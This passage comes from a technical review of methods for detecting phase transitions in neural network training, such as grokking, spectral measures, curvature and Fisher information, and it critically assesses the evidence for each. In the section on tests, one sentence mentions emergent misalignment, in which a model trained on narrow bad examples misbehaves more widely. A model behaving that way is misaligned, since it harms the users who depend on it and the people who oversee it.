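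The formula also has no minimum size for a break, so it returns a date for any curve, even pure noise. Dates picked at random from a 10,000-step run would average about 5,000 and count as hidden. But only 3.1% of the clusters from random directions had a hidden breakthrough, so the high count probably reflects something about the Hessian directions. Kangaslahti and colleagues also think the choice of directions is the main reason.

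A hidden breakthrough may not reflect a change in what the model can do. A token's actual change in loss is the sum of the changes along all directions, including the millions that POLCA leaves out. If the token's exact loss is flat while its projected loss along b drops, its loss must be rising along other directions by about the same amount. The weights may be reorganising in a way that matters later, but the predictions for that token haven't improved yet. An analyst can check whether predictions have improved by plotting each cluster's exact loss next to its projected loss, as the paper does. In its plots for the two leading directions, the changes in exact loss are smoother and harder to see than the changes in projected loss.

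### POLCA on Wikipedia

In the second experiment, Kangaslahti and colleagues used a transformer with 40 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia, and followed 12,600 tokens. They had no known skills to compare the clusters with, so they labelled them by grammar. A program tagged each token and the three before it with parts of speech. A cluster got a simple label if one or two tags covered at least 70% of its tokens at any one of these four positions. Of 30 directions, four failed the test for oscillation, and 22 of the other 26 had at least one cluster with a simple label.

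The researchers then refined the labels by hand, using each cluster's most frequent tokens and the ten examples nearest its centre. One cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss on noun phrases that rename the noun before them moved opposite to the loss on similar-looking phrases that don't, such as items in a list. Clusters of exact losses had breakthroughs only very early in training and revealed only one skill, continuing a noun that spans several tokens.

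This is weaker evidence than the addition experiment. Nouns and punctuation are so common that some random groups of tokens would also get a simple label, and the paper gives no count for random groups to compare with 22 out of 26. Ten examples near the centre may not represent a cluster of at least 300 tokens. The paper also has no independent measure of when the model learned any of these constructions, so the experiment tests whether the clusters make sense but not whether the boundaries are in the right place.

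Kangaslahti and colleagues say the best choice of directions is still an open question, and one Hessian direction may mix several concepts. Their labels can describe only grammatical patterns, so the directions without a simple label may well contain other skills. They have tried POLCA only on small models, where they could compute Hessians and save checkpoints often.

### Losses that fluctuate together

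Hennick and Corlouer (2026), in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, use per-example losses without a Hessian or clustering. They reason that a new ability affects many examples at once, so the losses on those examples should begin to rise and fall together when training starts to move the weights along a direction the examples share. This may happen before the ability works well enough to lower the average loss.

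The analyst picks a fixed set of examples, called the probe set, and records the loss on each one at regular intervals. For a sliding window of recent readings, the analyst then computes the covariance of every pair of losses:

C(i, j) = the average over the window of (loss i − its mean) × (loss j − its mean)

Hennick and Corlouer call this table of covariances the 2-datapoint reduced density matrix, a term from quantum physics. A second version replaces the window with small random changes to the weights of a single checkpoint. This version is useful in the first few steps, before the window has filled.

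The eigenvalues of C are about equal if the losses fluctuate independently and by similar amounts, but one is much larger than the rest if many losses move together. The spectral heat capacity, which is the variance of the eigenvalues, measures how unequal they are. So does the participation ratio, (sum of eigenvalues)² / (sum of squared eigenvalues), which is roughly the number of independent patterns of movement.

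For example, take four examples whose losses each have a variance of 1, and let the correlation between every pair rise from 0 to 0.8:

| Correlation | Eigenvalues | Spectral heat capacity | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 2.2, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.48 | 2.70 |
| 0.8 | 3.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.92 | 1.37 |

The average loss could stay constant throughout. A peak in the heat capacity is the proposed sign of a transition. Hennick and Corlouer also interpret the order of the changes. They take a rise in the heat capacity before the participation ratio to mean that one direction dominated at first and others joined later, and the reverse order to mean that several directions were active before one became dominant.

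That reading needs some care because the heat capacity and the participation ratio are closely linked. For n examples whose eigenvalues have mean μ and variance v, the participation ratio is nμ²/(μ² + v). If the total fluctuation stays constant, one number must fall whenever the other rises, as in the table. They can rise together only if the total fluctuation also grows, which can happen for unrelated reasons. For example, if a higher learning rate makes every loss fluctuate twice as much, the eigenvalues grow fourfold. A nonzero heat capacity then grows sixteenfold, while the participation ratio doesn't change.

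The window length also affects the eigenvalues. A window of 20 readings gives at most 19 nonzero eigenvalues, so with 100 examples the eigenvalues are unequal even when the losses are independent.

### Tests and objections

Hennick and Corlouer tested the method on four kinds of transition whose timing they could measure separately: the learning stages of deep linear networks, grokking, the formation of induction heads, and emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow examples of bad behaviour starts to behave badly more widely. They report that the heat capacity gave early warning in essentially all of these settings without tuning.

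All four settings contain a transition, however, so they can't show how often the signal appears when there isn't one. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) criticises the work for reporting no false-alarm rate, no lead time and no comparison with simpler signals. Howe tested a different spectral measure, which also needed no labels, and it seemed to predict grokking 34,200 steps ahead. But in a follow-up test planned in advance, it raised false alarms on new runs that had no such transition. It had mostly been detecting a change that Howe had made to the training, not the approach of grokking.

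An early reader of Hennick and Corlouer's work made the more basic objection that a skill learned gradually should also make losses move together. For example, if four losses have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 and all fall steadily by D over the window, the shared decline adds D²/12 to each variance and covariance, so the correlation is (D²/12) / (1 + D²/12). At D ≈ 6.9, the correlation is 0.8 even without a sudden change, the same as in the last row of the table.

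The shape of the signal over time is probably more useful for telling a steady decline from a sudden drop than the threshold for how far one eigenvalue must stand above the rest. A steady decline keeps the heat capacity high for as long as it continues, while a sudden drop produces a peak that lasts about as long as the window and the drop combined. Subtracting each loss's trend within the window would remove most of the effect of a steady decline, but would also weaken the signal from a real drop that takes up most of the window.

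The probe set also limits the method, which can detect only changes that affect the losses on those examples. Hennick and Corlouer found that a small random sample was enough for simple tasks, but they expect larger models to need carefully chosen examples. Choosing them means deciding in advance which abilities to watch for, which makes the method less skill-agnostic.

Some changes may not affect the loss on any example at first. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) reports that models form some internal features before the task loss falls at all. These features compute intermediate steps and don't improve the answer on their own, but experiments that removed individual features showed that the model needs them to do the task. An analyst has to look at the weights or activations to find when they form.

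## What do weight norms, weight spectra and update directions show?

A checkpoint can hold millions of weights, so an analyst has to reduce them to a few numbers to plot them over time. The simplest summary is the L2 norm, which measures the weights' overall size as the square root of the sum of their squares. For example, a layer whose weight matrix has the rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) has a norm of √(1 + 4 + 4 + 1) = √10, or about 3.16.

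Singular values give more detail than the norm because they measure how much a matrix stretches inputs in different directions. The example matrix turns (1, 1) into (3, 3), which is three times as long, and (1, −1) into (−1, 1), which is the same length, so its singular values are 3 and 1. Their squares add up to 10, the square of the norm. A layer's singular values make up its spectrum.

Effective rank estimates how many directions matter in a matrix. To calculate it, divide each squared singular value by the sum of the squares, then take the exponential of the entropy of these shares. If the singular values are 3 and 1, their squares are 9 and 1, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and the effective rank is exp(−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 1.38, compared with 2 if the two singular values were equal.

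In a trained layer with hundreds of singular values, a few are often far larger than the rest. The heavy-tail exponent α describes how quickly the large ones thin out. If the density of the squared singular values λ falls as λ^(−α), then doubling a cutoff divides the number of values above it by 2^(α−1), which is 2 at α = 2 and 8 at α = 4. A lower α therefore means a heavier tail. The usual estimate from the n values at or above a starting point λ_min is

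α = 1 + n / (sum of ln(λ / λ_min))

For the values 1, 2, 4 and 8, this gives an α of 1.96 if the tail starts at 1, 2.44 if it starts at 2 and 3.89 if it starts at 4. A program that picks a different starting point at the next checkpoint can therefore report a large change in α when the weights have hardly changed.

### Why weight decay lowers the norm

AdamW, a common optimiser, applies weight decay by multiplying every weight by a factor slightly less than 1 at each step. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, the factor is 0.999, which would halve the weights in about 690 steps if nothing opposed it. While a network memorises its training data, the gradients of the loss strongly oppose the decay, and the weight norm can rise. Once the training loss is close to zero, those gradients are small, so the decay outweighs them and the norm falls.

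If weight decay shrank every weight, the loss would rise again. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) argues that the weights instead move along the set of solutions with zero training loss, in the direction that lowers the norm fastest. Its example is a model with three weights that learns to add three numbers from one training example, in which all three inputs are 1 and the answer is 3. Any weights that sum to 3 fit this example. The weights (3, 0, 0) have a norm of 3, but they give 6 instead of 3 for the inputs 2, 0 and 1. The solution with the lowest norm is (1, 1, 1), which has a norm of about 1.73 and adds any three numbers correctly. After fitting the example, the model moves to that solution. In this task the solution with the lowest norm is also the correct rule, but that may not hold for other tasks.

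### The norm as a detector

In Nanda and colleagues' run on sums modulo 113, the weight norm curve has an inflection point at each stage of grokking. These points might reveal the stages, though Nanda and colleagues had already identified the stages by analyzing the network's internals. *Understanding Grokking Through A Robustness Viewpoint* (2023) reports that the norm usually starts to fall before test accuracy rises, so dating the transition by the norm's peak would place it too early.

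A threshold on the weight norm works better, at least within one setup. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, trained small networks on modular addition and recorded the norm when test accuracy reached 90%. With sums modulo 59, the norm was between 54.8 and 56.4 whether they trained on 30% or 65% of the addition table. With stronger weight decay, it stayed between 48.7 and 49.1 across a tenfold change in learning rate, although the time to grok changed sevenfold. The norm falls by less than 2% while accuracy climbs from 80% to 95%, so it would probably cross a well-calibrated threshold close to the transition.

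The weight norm is hard to calibrate as a marker of grokking because the norm at which grokking occurs depends on the training settings. It fell from 63 to 49 as weight decay increased from 0.3 to 3, and rose from 42 to 67 as the modulus increased from 29 to 97. To calibrate it, an analyst would need an earlier run with the same settings and a known grokking time.

The network doesn't have to reach any particular norm either. In a second experiment, Truong and colleagues rescaled all the weights after every step, starting between memorisation and grokking, to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of its usual value. The networks grokked at whatever norm they were held at, but higher norms delayed it:

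| Norm held at | Median steps to grok |
|---|---|
| 0.85 × usual | 1,492 |
| 1.00 × usual | 4,077 |
| 1.15 × usual | 13,426 |
| 1.30 × usual | 27,925 |

Up to about 1.25 times the usual norm, each extra 10% roughly doubles the delay before grokking. At 1.30 times, no run grokked within 20,000 steps, so a shorter experiment would have suggested that a high norm prevents grokking. Rescaling only once left the time to grok within about 15% of normal, because training soon brought the norm back. These runs show that the norm affects when grokking happens, but they are also evidence against using it as a detector, because repeated rescaling keeps the norm constant while the network groks.

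Networks can also grok while the norm rises. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) shows this in a two-layer network trained on modular arithmetic without weight decay, and *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports the same pattern, with the norm ending higher than it started. However, Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or other regularisation, so whether grokking needs regularisation depends on the setup.

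A low norm doesn't guarantee generalisation either. When Truong and colleagues held the weight norm of a network trained on sums modulo 31 at 85% of its usual grokking norm, the network memorised the training data but didn't grok in the time allowed. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) tests a more refined measure, the null-space weight norm, which counts only the part of the weights that, to a first approximation, doesn't affect the training outputs. In the three-number example, (3, 0, 0) is (1, 1, 1) plus (2, −1, −1), and only the second part counts. By the end of training, this norm was lower in every configuration that grokked than in every one that only memorised. Early in training the two groups overlapped, so no common threshold could predict which runs would grok.

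Many transformers also have normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard size. If every weight feeding into such a layer doubles, the layer's output stays the same but the total norm goes up. In Truong and colleagues' transformer with normalisation, the total norm at grokking varied by 15–17% across training fractions, while the norm of the unembedding, the final matrix that turns activations into predictions, varied by only 3–5%. For such models, an analyst should track the unembedding norm separately.

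### Spectra of single layers

Weight spectra can change in ways that the weight norm does not show. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a three-layer network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for 10 million steps without weight decay. Test accuracy rose after about 100,000 steps, peaked at about 1 million and then collapsed, which they call anti-grokking, while training accuracy stayed perfect. The average α of the first two layers was 4.0 at step 100,000, 2.9 at 1 million and 1.1 at 10 million. Without weight decay, the norm was rising and did not distinguish the collapse. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), an earlier version, reports that α also tracks grokking when weight decay is used.

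According to the theory behind the method, a layer generalises best at α = 2 and overfits below it. That would give a fixed threshold, which the weight norm lacks, but α averaged 2.9 at peak accuracy and was 3.6 in the first layer. Prakash and Martin describe α's sharp drop as coinciding with grokking, but they date the drop to between steps 10,000 and 100,000, and most of the rise in their accuracy curve comes after that.

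Their main signal for the collapse is what they call a correlation trap. They shuffle the entries of a weight matrix, which destroys any pattern in their arrangement, and compare the resulting spectrum with the one that random matrix theory predicts for independent entries. A trap is a singular value far above the predicted range. Shuffling preserves the average weight and any extreme weights, so a trap indicates that one of these has changed. For example, random weights with a standard deviation of 0.1 in a 200 × 200 matrix give singular values up to about 2.8. Adding 0.05 to every weight creates a singular value of about 10, which shuffling can't remove. The two layers had no traps before or at peak accuracy, but averaged 7.5 and 1 traps respectively after the collapse. Traps also appeared with weight decay, although accuracy then fell only slightly, so a trap doesn't show how much accuracy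 the model has lost.

On modular addition, α is hard to use because the power law covers the whole spectrum instead of just its tail. In one layer, α rose to 3.1 during the collapse, whereas it fell in the digit network. Martin also wrote the software that computes these measures, so an independent test would be useful.

Other spectral changes come after the transition. In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), Xu trained small transformers to track how deeply brackets are nested, a task called Dyck-1. The three largest singular values of one attention matrix started almost equal, at 1.39, 1.36 and 1.34, and were still close when the models grokked, between steps 600 and 1,400. By step 20,000 in one run, weight decay had reduced the second to below 0.001 and left the first at 1.24. The matrix's effective rank would have fallen sharply, but the timing of that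 fall would show when weight decay shrank the singular values, not when the model generalised. In modular arithmetic, however, Xu's *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) finds that the two leading singular values become nearly equal before grokking and separate as the model generalises.

### Xu's spectral edge method

Instead of the weights themselves, an analyst can look at the directions in which they have recently moved. Xu calls the boundary between the few leading directions and the rest the spectral edge. The method is skill-agnostic and has five steps:

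1. Write the weights at each checkpoint as one long vector, and subtract neighbouring checkpoints to get the updates.
2. Stack the last W updates as the rows of a matrix X.
3. Multiply every pair of updates together entry by entry and add up the products. The results form the Gram matrix, G = XXᵀ, which is only W × W however large the model is.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of G. Their square roots are the singular values σ₁, σ₂, σ₃ and so on of X.
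5. Move the window forward and follow the gap g₂₃ = σ₂² − σ₃².

A large leading eigenvalue means that most of the recent movement was along one direction. But the gap also depends on how long the updates are. Here are three windows with three updates each:

| Window | Eigenvalues of G | Share of the largest | Gap g₂₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three unequal directions | 9, 4, 1 | 64% | 3 |
| Same directions, every update a fifth as long | 0.36, 0.16, 0.04 | 64% | 0.12 |
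| Same total movement, nearly all in one direction | 13.7, 0.21, 0.09 | 98% | 0.12 |

The gap falls 25-fold in both of the lower rows, although the directions change only in the last. As the gap falls, the second eigenvalue gets closer to the third, yet Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, takes a falling gap to mean that the top two directions are separating from the rest. A falling gap would fit either a collapse onto one direction, which is how Xu interprets it in other papers, or a general shrinking of the updates. Plotting the ratio σ₂/σ₃ together with the total movement would help distinguish these two explanations, because the ratio doesn't depend on the updates' length.

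### The test on 36 runs

Xu tested the method on two-layer transformers trained on six operations modulo 97, with weight decay of 1 or 0 and three random seeds each. The models could grok addition, subtraction, multiplication and x² + y², but not x² + xy + y² or x³ + xy. The window held 20 updates of the attention weights.

| Runs | Gap declined | Mean size of decline |
|---|---|---|
| Four learnable operations, weight decay | 12 of 12 | 40× |
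| Four learnable operations, no weight decay | 0 of 12 | 1.2× |
| Two other operations, weight decay | 1 of 6 | 1.5× |
| Two other operations, no weight decay | 0 of 6 | 1.1× |

The gap declined in all 12 runs that grokked, by factors of 15 to 110, and in only 1 of the 24 controls. However, 18 of the controls also lacked weight decay, so weight decay, rather than grokking, may explain the decline. With weight decay, each update includes a term proportional to the current weights. This term shrinks as the norm falls, and it points in nearly the same direction from one checkpoint to the next. Both properties affect the gap, whatever the model is learning.

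Some evidence suggests that weight decay affects the spectrum before grokking. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) reports that early in training, well before any run grokked, a ratio of neighbouring singular values averaged 1.40 with weight decay and 2.58 without it.

The six controls that kept weight decay are the most informative, and one of them showed a decline. Even if the six were independent, one false alarm in six would be compatible with a true rate from under 1% to 64%. The decline also may not have been a false alarm, because two papers describe it differently. The 36-run paper describes the exception as a late event at step 41,700 in an operation that never grokked. *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, which repeats the analysis with a window of 10, describes it as an x² + y² run without weight decay that grokked unusually late. If the second description is right, the exception supports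 the method, because the gap followed grokking in a run without weight decay.

The declines compare the gap early in training with its value at or after grokking. Choosing those points requires test accuracy, so the experiment shows that the gap differs between types of run, but not that an analyst could date grokking from the gap alone. The 20-update window may also be too long to date grokking. In the companion study of the same operations, Xu saved the attention weights every 100 steps. If the 36-run test used the same spacing, the window spans 2,000 steps, which is about how long the fastest models took to grok.

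Xu extended the test to Dyck-1 and to SCAN, a task of turning commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The gap declined 33-fold on average for Dyck-1 and 43-fold for SCAN, although in one of the six runs it declined only 4.5-fold. Grokking came so early that the windows held just three and five updates. Xu retrained two runs with more frequent checkpoints, and in both the gap oscillated instead of falling steadily. The *Early-Warning Signals* paper lists no false positives among the six controls, by which it means that none of them grokked. According to Xu's later account, the controls' gaps also fell, but more gradually. An analyst using the method as a detector would therefore need a rule for how sudden a decline must be.

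All of these results come from one author, on small tasks, and several of the papers appear to reuse the same training runs. An independent test could separate grokking from weight decay by including more runs that keep weight decay but never generalise, for example because they have too little data, and networks that grok without weight decay, like those in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. If the gap declined in the second group but not the first, its decline would be linked to generalisation rather than weight decay.

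### Language models and random projection

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories*, applied the method to two language models that don't grok. Xu trained the first, which had 51 million weights, on simple children's stories for 10,000 steps with each of four seeds, saving it every 200 steps and using windows of 10 updates. The ratio σ₂/σ₃ rose until about step 5,000, stayed high until about step 7,000 and collapsed at about step 7,500 in all four runs. Validation loss, the loss on text held out from training, levelled off at the same time or one checkpoint later. But in two of the four runs, a much simpler measure, the length of the average update, followed validation loss more closely than the ratio did.

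In the second model, GPT-2 with 124 million weights, σ₂/σ₃ had the weakest link to validation loss of all the ratios Xu lists, and σ₃/σ₄ had the strongest. Xu presents this as the method adjusting to a harder task. But if an analyst needs validation loss to choose the ratio, a close match between the ratio and the loss is less surprising. The number of dominant directions also varies with the optimiser. On the 51-million-weight model, Xu finds two with AdamW and one with Muon.

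Whether the ratio or validation loss changes first also depends on the window length. With 10 updates, validation loss changed one checkpoint before the matching change in the ratio in both models. With 20 updates, the ratio led by one checkpoint in the smaller model, and the two moved together in GPT-2. With 30 updates, the ratio led by two checkpoints in GPT-2. Xu attributes this to longer windows capturing slower trends. How the windows were dated could also matter. A window dated by its first update includes later updates, which alone can make the ratio appear to lead. If Xu dated the windows by their last update, a longer window would add only older information, which should make the ratio respond later. Either way, a lead that appears only at some window lengths is weak evidence that the spectrum gives early warning.

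Xu switched GPT-2 to a different collection of web text at step 17,800, and the ratio σ₃/σ₄ changed most steeply at step 18,000. The learning-rate schedule changed at the same step as the data, so the experiment can't show which change affected the ratio. Validation loss also dropped at that point, from 3.29 to 3.16. Xu acknowledges that the method has no practical advantage over validation loss at this scale, but expects it to be more useful for grokking, where training loss doesn't signal the transition in advance.

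Full updates take a lot of storage, but the Gram matrix requires only their inner products, which random projection approximately preserves. The analyst draws d random directions, takes the inner product of each update with each direction, and stores the d results. The number of directions depends on the accuracy wanted and the number of updates, not on the size of the model. With 10 updates and d = 100, the ratio computed from projected updates differed from the exact one by 5.7% on average for GPT-2. For the smaller model, the average error was 7.4% and the largest was 20.2%. Using 500 directions reduced the average error to about 3% for both models.

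Whether an error of 5.7% is small enough depends on how much the ratio changes. In the smaller model, the ratio rises from about 1.2 to a peak of about 1.75, so its overall shape is still visible with an error of 7.4%. In GPT-2, σ₃/σ₄ averages only about 1.08 and peaks near 1.13, so an error of 5.7%, or about 0.06, is larger than the difference between the average and the peak. Using the same random directions at every checkpoint may make the errors in neighbouring windows similar, so the measured changes over time could be more accurate than these figures suggest. Even so, 100 numbers per checkpoint look like too few to detect a change this small.

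## Do curvature and gradient statistics mark transitions?

Besides the weights, an analyst can study how the loss would change if the weights moved a little. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and it equals the curvature in the direction where the loss curves upward most. The trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues. For a model with two weights, x and y, and the loss ½(20x² + y²), the eigenvalues are 20 and 1, so the sharpness is 20 and the trace is 21.

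Other statistics come from the gradients of single examples. Suppose a model has one weight and two training examples, whose gradients are 3 and −1. Gradient noise is the spread around the average gradient, which is 1, so the variance here is 4. Fisher information measures how strongly the model's predicted probabilities respond to small changes in the weights. Its trace is the average squared length of the single-example gradients, computed using answers sampled from the model's own predictions. Researchers often use the true answers instead, which gives (9 + 1)/2 = 5 here. This version equals the squared average gradient plus the noise, here 1 + 4, so it can rise because of an increase in either one.

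### Estimating curvature without the full matrix

A model with 10 million weights has a Hessian with 100 trillion entries, too many to store. But an analyst can multiply the Hessian H by a vector v without writing H down, because the product is the rate at which the gradient g changes as the weights w move along v:

Hv ≈ [g(w + εv) − g(w)] / ε, for a small ε

Automatic differentiation gives the exact product for roughly the cost of two backward passes, according to Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Curvature*.

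Power iteration finds the sharpness by repeatedly multiplying a vector by H and rescaling it until it points along the sharpest direction. In the two-weight example, the curvature along the starting vector (1, 1) is 10.5. One product turns the vector to (20, 1), where the curvature is already 19.95. Large models need many more products because a random vector in millions of dimensions barely overlaps with the sharpest direction. Ramasinghe and colleagues track sharpness during training with fewer than five products per step by starting from the direction found at the previous step.

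The Lanczos method uses the same products but keeps the earlier vectors. It makes each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones, then represents the Hessian within the resulting k directions as a k × k matrix. The largest and smallest eigenvalues of this matrix quickly approach those of the Hessian. Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, saved further time by using only 5% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

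To estimate the trace of H, the analyst draws vectors v whose entries are randomly 1 or −1 and averages vᵀHv. If H has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the vector (1, 1) gives 6 and (1, −1) gives 2. Their average is 4, which is the trace.

### The edge of stability

Gradient descent on the loss ½ax² with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηa at each step. With a = 20 and η = 0.09, the factor is −0.8, so x changes sign at each step but shrinks toward 0. With η = 0.11, the factor is −1.2, so x still changes sign but grows in size. This growth happens whenever a is greater than 2/η.

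Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, showed that neural networks tend to train at this limit. They trained a small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using all of them in every step, with a learning rate of 0.01. The sharpness rose until it reached 2/0.01 = 200. The weights then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. But training didn't diverge, and the loss kept falling overall, with many small rises, while the sharpness hovered at or just above 200.

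A changepoint method applied to the sharpness would probably place a boundary where the rise stops. That boundary marks a real change in the optimisation, since the loss falls steadily before it and unevenly after it. However, the limit at which the sharpness stops rising depends on the learning rate. Halving the rate to 0.005 raises the limit to 400. When Cohen and colleagues cut the rate from 2/200 to 2/300 at step 6,000 of a run, the sharpness immediately started rising again and stopped at the new limit. In another run, with a rate of 2/600, the network reached 99% training accuracy before the sharpness reached the limit, so that boundary never appeared. Momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, also changes the limit. With a common form of momentum set to 0.9, it is 380 instead of 200. Sharpness therefore depends on the optimiser as well as on what the network is learning,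 and Cohen and colleagues say they don't know whether sharp solutions differ from others in any important way.

Jastrzębski and colleagues had earlier described a break-even point, where training first becomes unstable along the sharpest direction. Their condition also covers training on small batches. When the training set is much larger than the batch size B, training is stable along that direction if

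(1 − ηλ)² + η²s²/B ≤ 1

Here λ is the sharpness and s is the standard deviation, across examples, of the curvature along the sharpest direction. With η = 0.01, s = 600 and B = 100, the second term is 0.36 and the highest stable sharpness is 180. A smaller batch lowers this limit further. In their experiments with a small image network, a learning rate of 0.001 led to higher gradient noise than a rate of 0.01, even at the same training accuracy. So two networks that are equally good at a task can have quite different curvature and gradient statistics.

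Sharpness can also fall without the network learning anything new. Cohen and colleagues saw sharpness drop at the end of training with cross-entropy, the loss used for language models and most classifiers. The second derivative of this loss is small when the network gives the right answer with high confidence, so curvature falls as confidence grows.

### Learning-rate schedules and loss spikes in transformers

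Most transformers train with Adam or AdamW, which divide each weight's update by the size of its recent gradients. Stability depends on the preconditioned sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after the same rescaling. With the usual momentum of 0.9, the stability limit is about 38/η, where η is the learning rate.

*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) follows GPT-style models as the learning rate rises, stays constant and then falls. The preconditioned sharpness fell during warm-up, stayed at the limit during the constant phase and rose again as the learning rate fell. A boundary detector would find two clear bends in this curve, both at steps the experimenters had chosen in advance. Multiplying the sharpness by the learning rate should remove most of this effect, because the product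 stays near 38 as long as training remains at the limit.

Kalra and colleagues also used critical sharpness, a measure that takes less computation because it needs five or six evaluations of the loss and no Hessian. It equals 2/η_c, where η_c is the smallest learning rate at which the next training update would raise the loss. In public checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B, critical sharpness fell quickly at first and then rose for the rest of training. The learning rate was falling during almost all of that time, so they expected the schedule alone to cause the rise.

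Curvature also surges when training becomes unstable. Ramasinghe and colleagues found that loss spikes in large transformers coincide with surges in preconditioned sharpness. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) reports that in a model with 187 million weights, the curvature along the gradient exceeded 2/η as a spike began. With the same model and data, making Adam's running average of squared gradients respond faster reduced the number of spikes. These events therefore depend on how the optimiser scales its steps and are poor evidence of new structure.

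### The Fisher information peak in BERT

The best-known case of a gradient statistic changing along with a new structure comes from Chen and colleagues' study of BERT. They trained the 12-layer version on books and Wikipedia with three seeds and analysed the first 300,000 steps. The new structure, called syntactic attention structure, is a set of attention heads that each focus on a particular grammatical relation, such as the one between an adjective and its noun. To measure it, they found the word that a head's attention linked most strongly to each word and treated it as a guess at that word's grammatical parent. They chose the best head for each relation and scored the guesses on 1,000 newspaper articles.

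A jump in this score marks the first of the two onsets in BERT's steep loss drop, and a jump in the grammar test score marks the second. Fisher information rose sharply from the first onset to the second, then slowly declined.

The Fisher peak is not fully independent of the loss curve. Chen and colleagues approximated Fisher information by the squared length of the loss gradient. Under plain gradient descent with a small learning rate η, each step lowers the loss by about η times that quantity, so a peak during a steep drop gives the same information as the slope of the loss curve. For example, if the squared length is 0.5 and η is 0.01, the loss falls by about 0.005 per step. BERT was trained with AdamW, which weakens this link but probably doesn't remove it. The approximation also squares the gradient of an average loss, so opposing gradients from different examples can cancel. In the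 two-example case above, it gives 1 instead of 5.

The second measure, intrinsic dimension, doesn't have this problem. It estimates how many directions the model's internal representations vary in. For each text's representation, the analyst divides the distance to the second-nearest neighbour by the distance to the nearest. The two distances are almost equal in a space with many dimensions, so a simple estimate of the dimension is 1 divided by the average logarithm of this ratio. An average of 0.1, for example, gives 10 dimensions. Chen and colleagues applied such a method to BERT's representation of a special token at the start of each text. The dimension fell steeply just before the attention structure appeared, rose between the two onsets and fell again afterwards.

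The direction of the change differs between tasks, though. In *Topological Signatures of Grokking* (2026), a transformer learns addition modulo 197. The local intrinsic dimension of its representations rises to between 20 and 25 during memorisation, then drops to about 5 when the model groks. In BERT, the dimension was rising before its grammar scores improved.

Chen and colleagues checked whether unusually large optimiser steps could have caused the abrupt changes. Warm-up ended at step 10,000, well before the loss drop, and the learning rate then declined steadily. They also replotted the run against the weight norm, the weights' distance from initialisation and the total distance they had travelled, and the transitions remained abrupt. But they allow that different training settings might make such transitions disappear. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025)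 uses the same attention score on Pythia and GPT-2 models and finds that the transition depends on the number of updates as well as the number of tokens, so changing the batch size changes when it happens.

### Swapping the order of two batches

Xu's work on grokking includes a curvature measure, the commutator defect, that doesn't require a Hessian. The analyst takes one gradient step on batch A and then one on batch B, returns to the starting weights, and repeats the steps in the opposite order. The defect is the distance between the two end points, divided by the lengths of the two steps taken from the starting weights. If the gradients don't change as the weights move, the order makes no difference and the defect is zero.

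Xu found that on modular arithmetic with a learning rate of 0.001, the defect began to grow 600 to 1,600 steps before grokking. But it also grew 30- to 50-fold on the two operations that the models never learned to generalise. The rule for detecting an onset requires a tenfold rise over the first few readings and a value above 20, so runs without grokking could easily meet the first condition.

The defect can grow without any increase in curvature. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and the losses on the two batches are ½(w − 1)² and ½(w + 1)². The curvature is 1 everywhere, and the defect is 2/(|w − 1| × |w + 1|). The defect grows 38-fold, from 0.25 at w = 3 to 9.5 at w = 1.1, only because the gradients shrink, as they tend to do when a network finishes memorising. With cross-entropy, curvature usually shrinks too, which would offset part of the effect. Plotting the gradient norm and the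 sharpness separately would show which changed.

The onset also poorly predicts when grokking happens. In three SCAN runs that differed only in seed, Xu found onsets at steps 1,000, 1,500 and 1,500, while grokking came at steps 1,800, 16,000 and 4,000, respectively. A fourth run, at a higher learning rate, grokked without any detected onset. On Dyck-1 with a learning rate of 0.001, all three onsets were at step 200. Readings were at least 100 steps apart, so step 200 was at most the third reading and was part of the baseline.

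Xu reports that on SCAN the lead time, from onset to grokking, grows as the grokking time to the power 1.18, and takes this as a sign that the warning improves in slower runs. An onset unrelated to grokking could produce much the same exponent. If the onset always came at step 1,000, the lead time would be 1,000 steps for a run that grokked at step 2,000 and 99,000 steps for one that grokked at step 100,000, which gives an exponent of 1.17.

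### When a curvature change reflects new structure

Comparison runs can help identify the cause of a curvature change. If the sharpness has levelled off because training reached the edge of stability, a new learning rate will move the plateau to a new value of 2/η, whatever the network has learned. A change caused by new structure should still occur close to when that structure forms if the seed, learning rate or batch size changes, and it should disappear if the structure is blocked. Chen and colleagues suppressed one such structure by penalizing attention between grammatically related words. With the penalty, neither onset was clear, and after 100,000 steps the grammar score was 67% instead of 74%. This is good evidence that the attention structure matters for grammar. If the Fisher peak also disappeared in such runs, that would link the peak to the structure, although the flatter loss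 curve alone could remove it.

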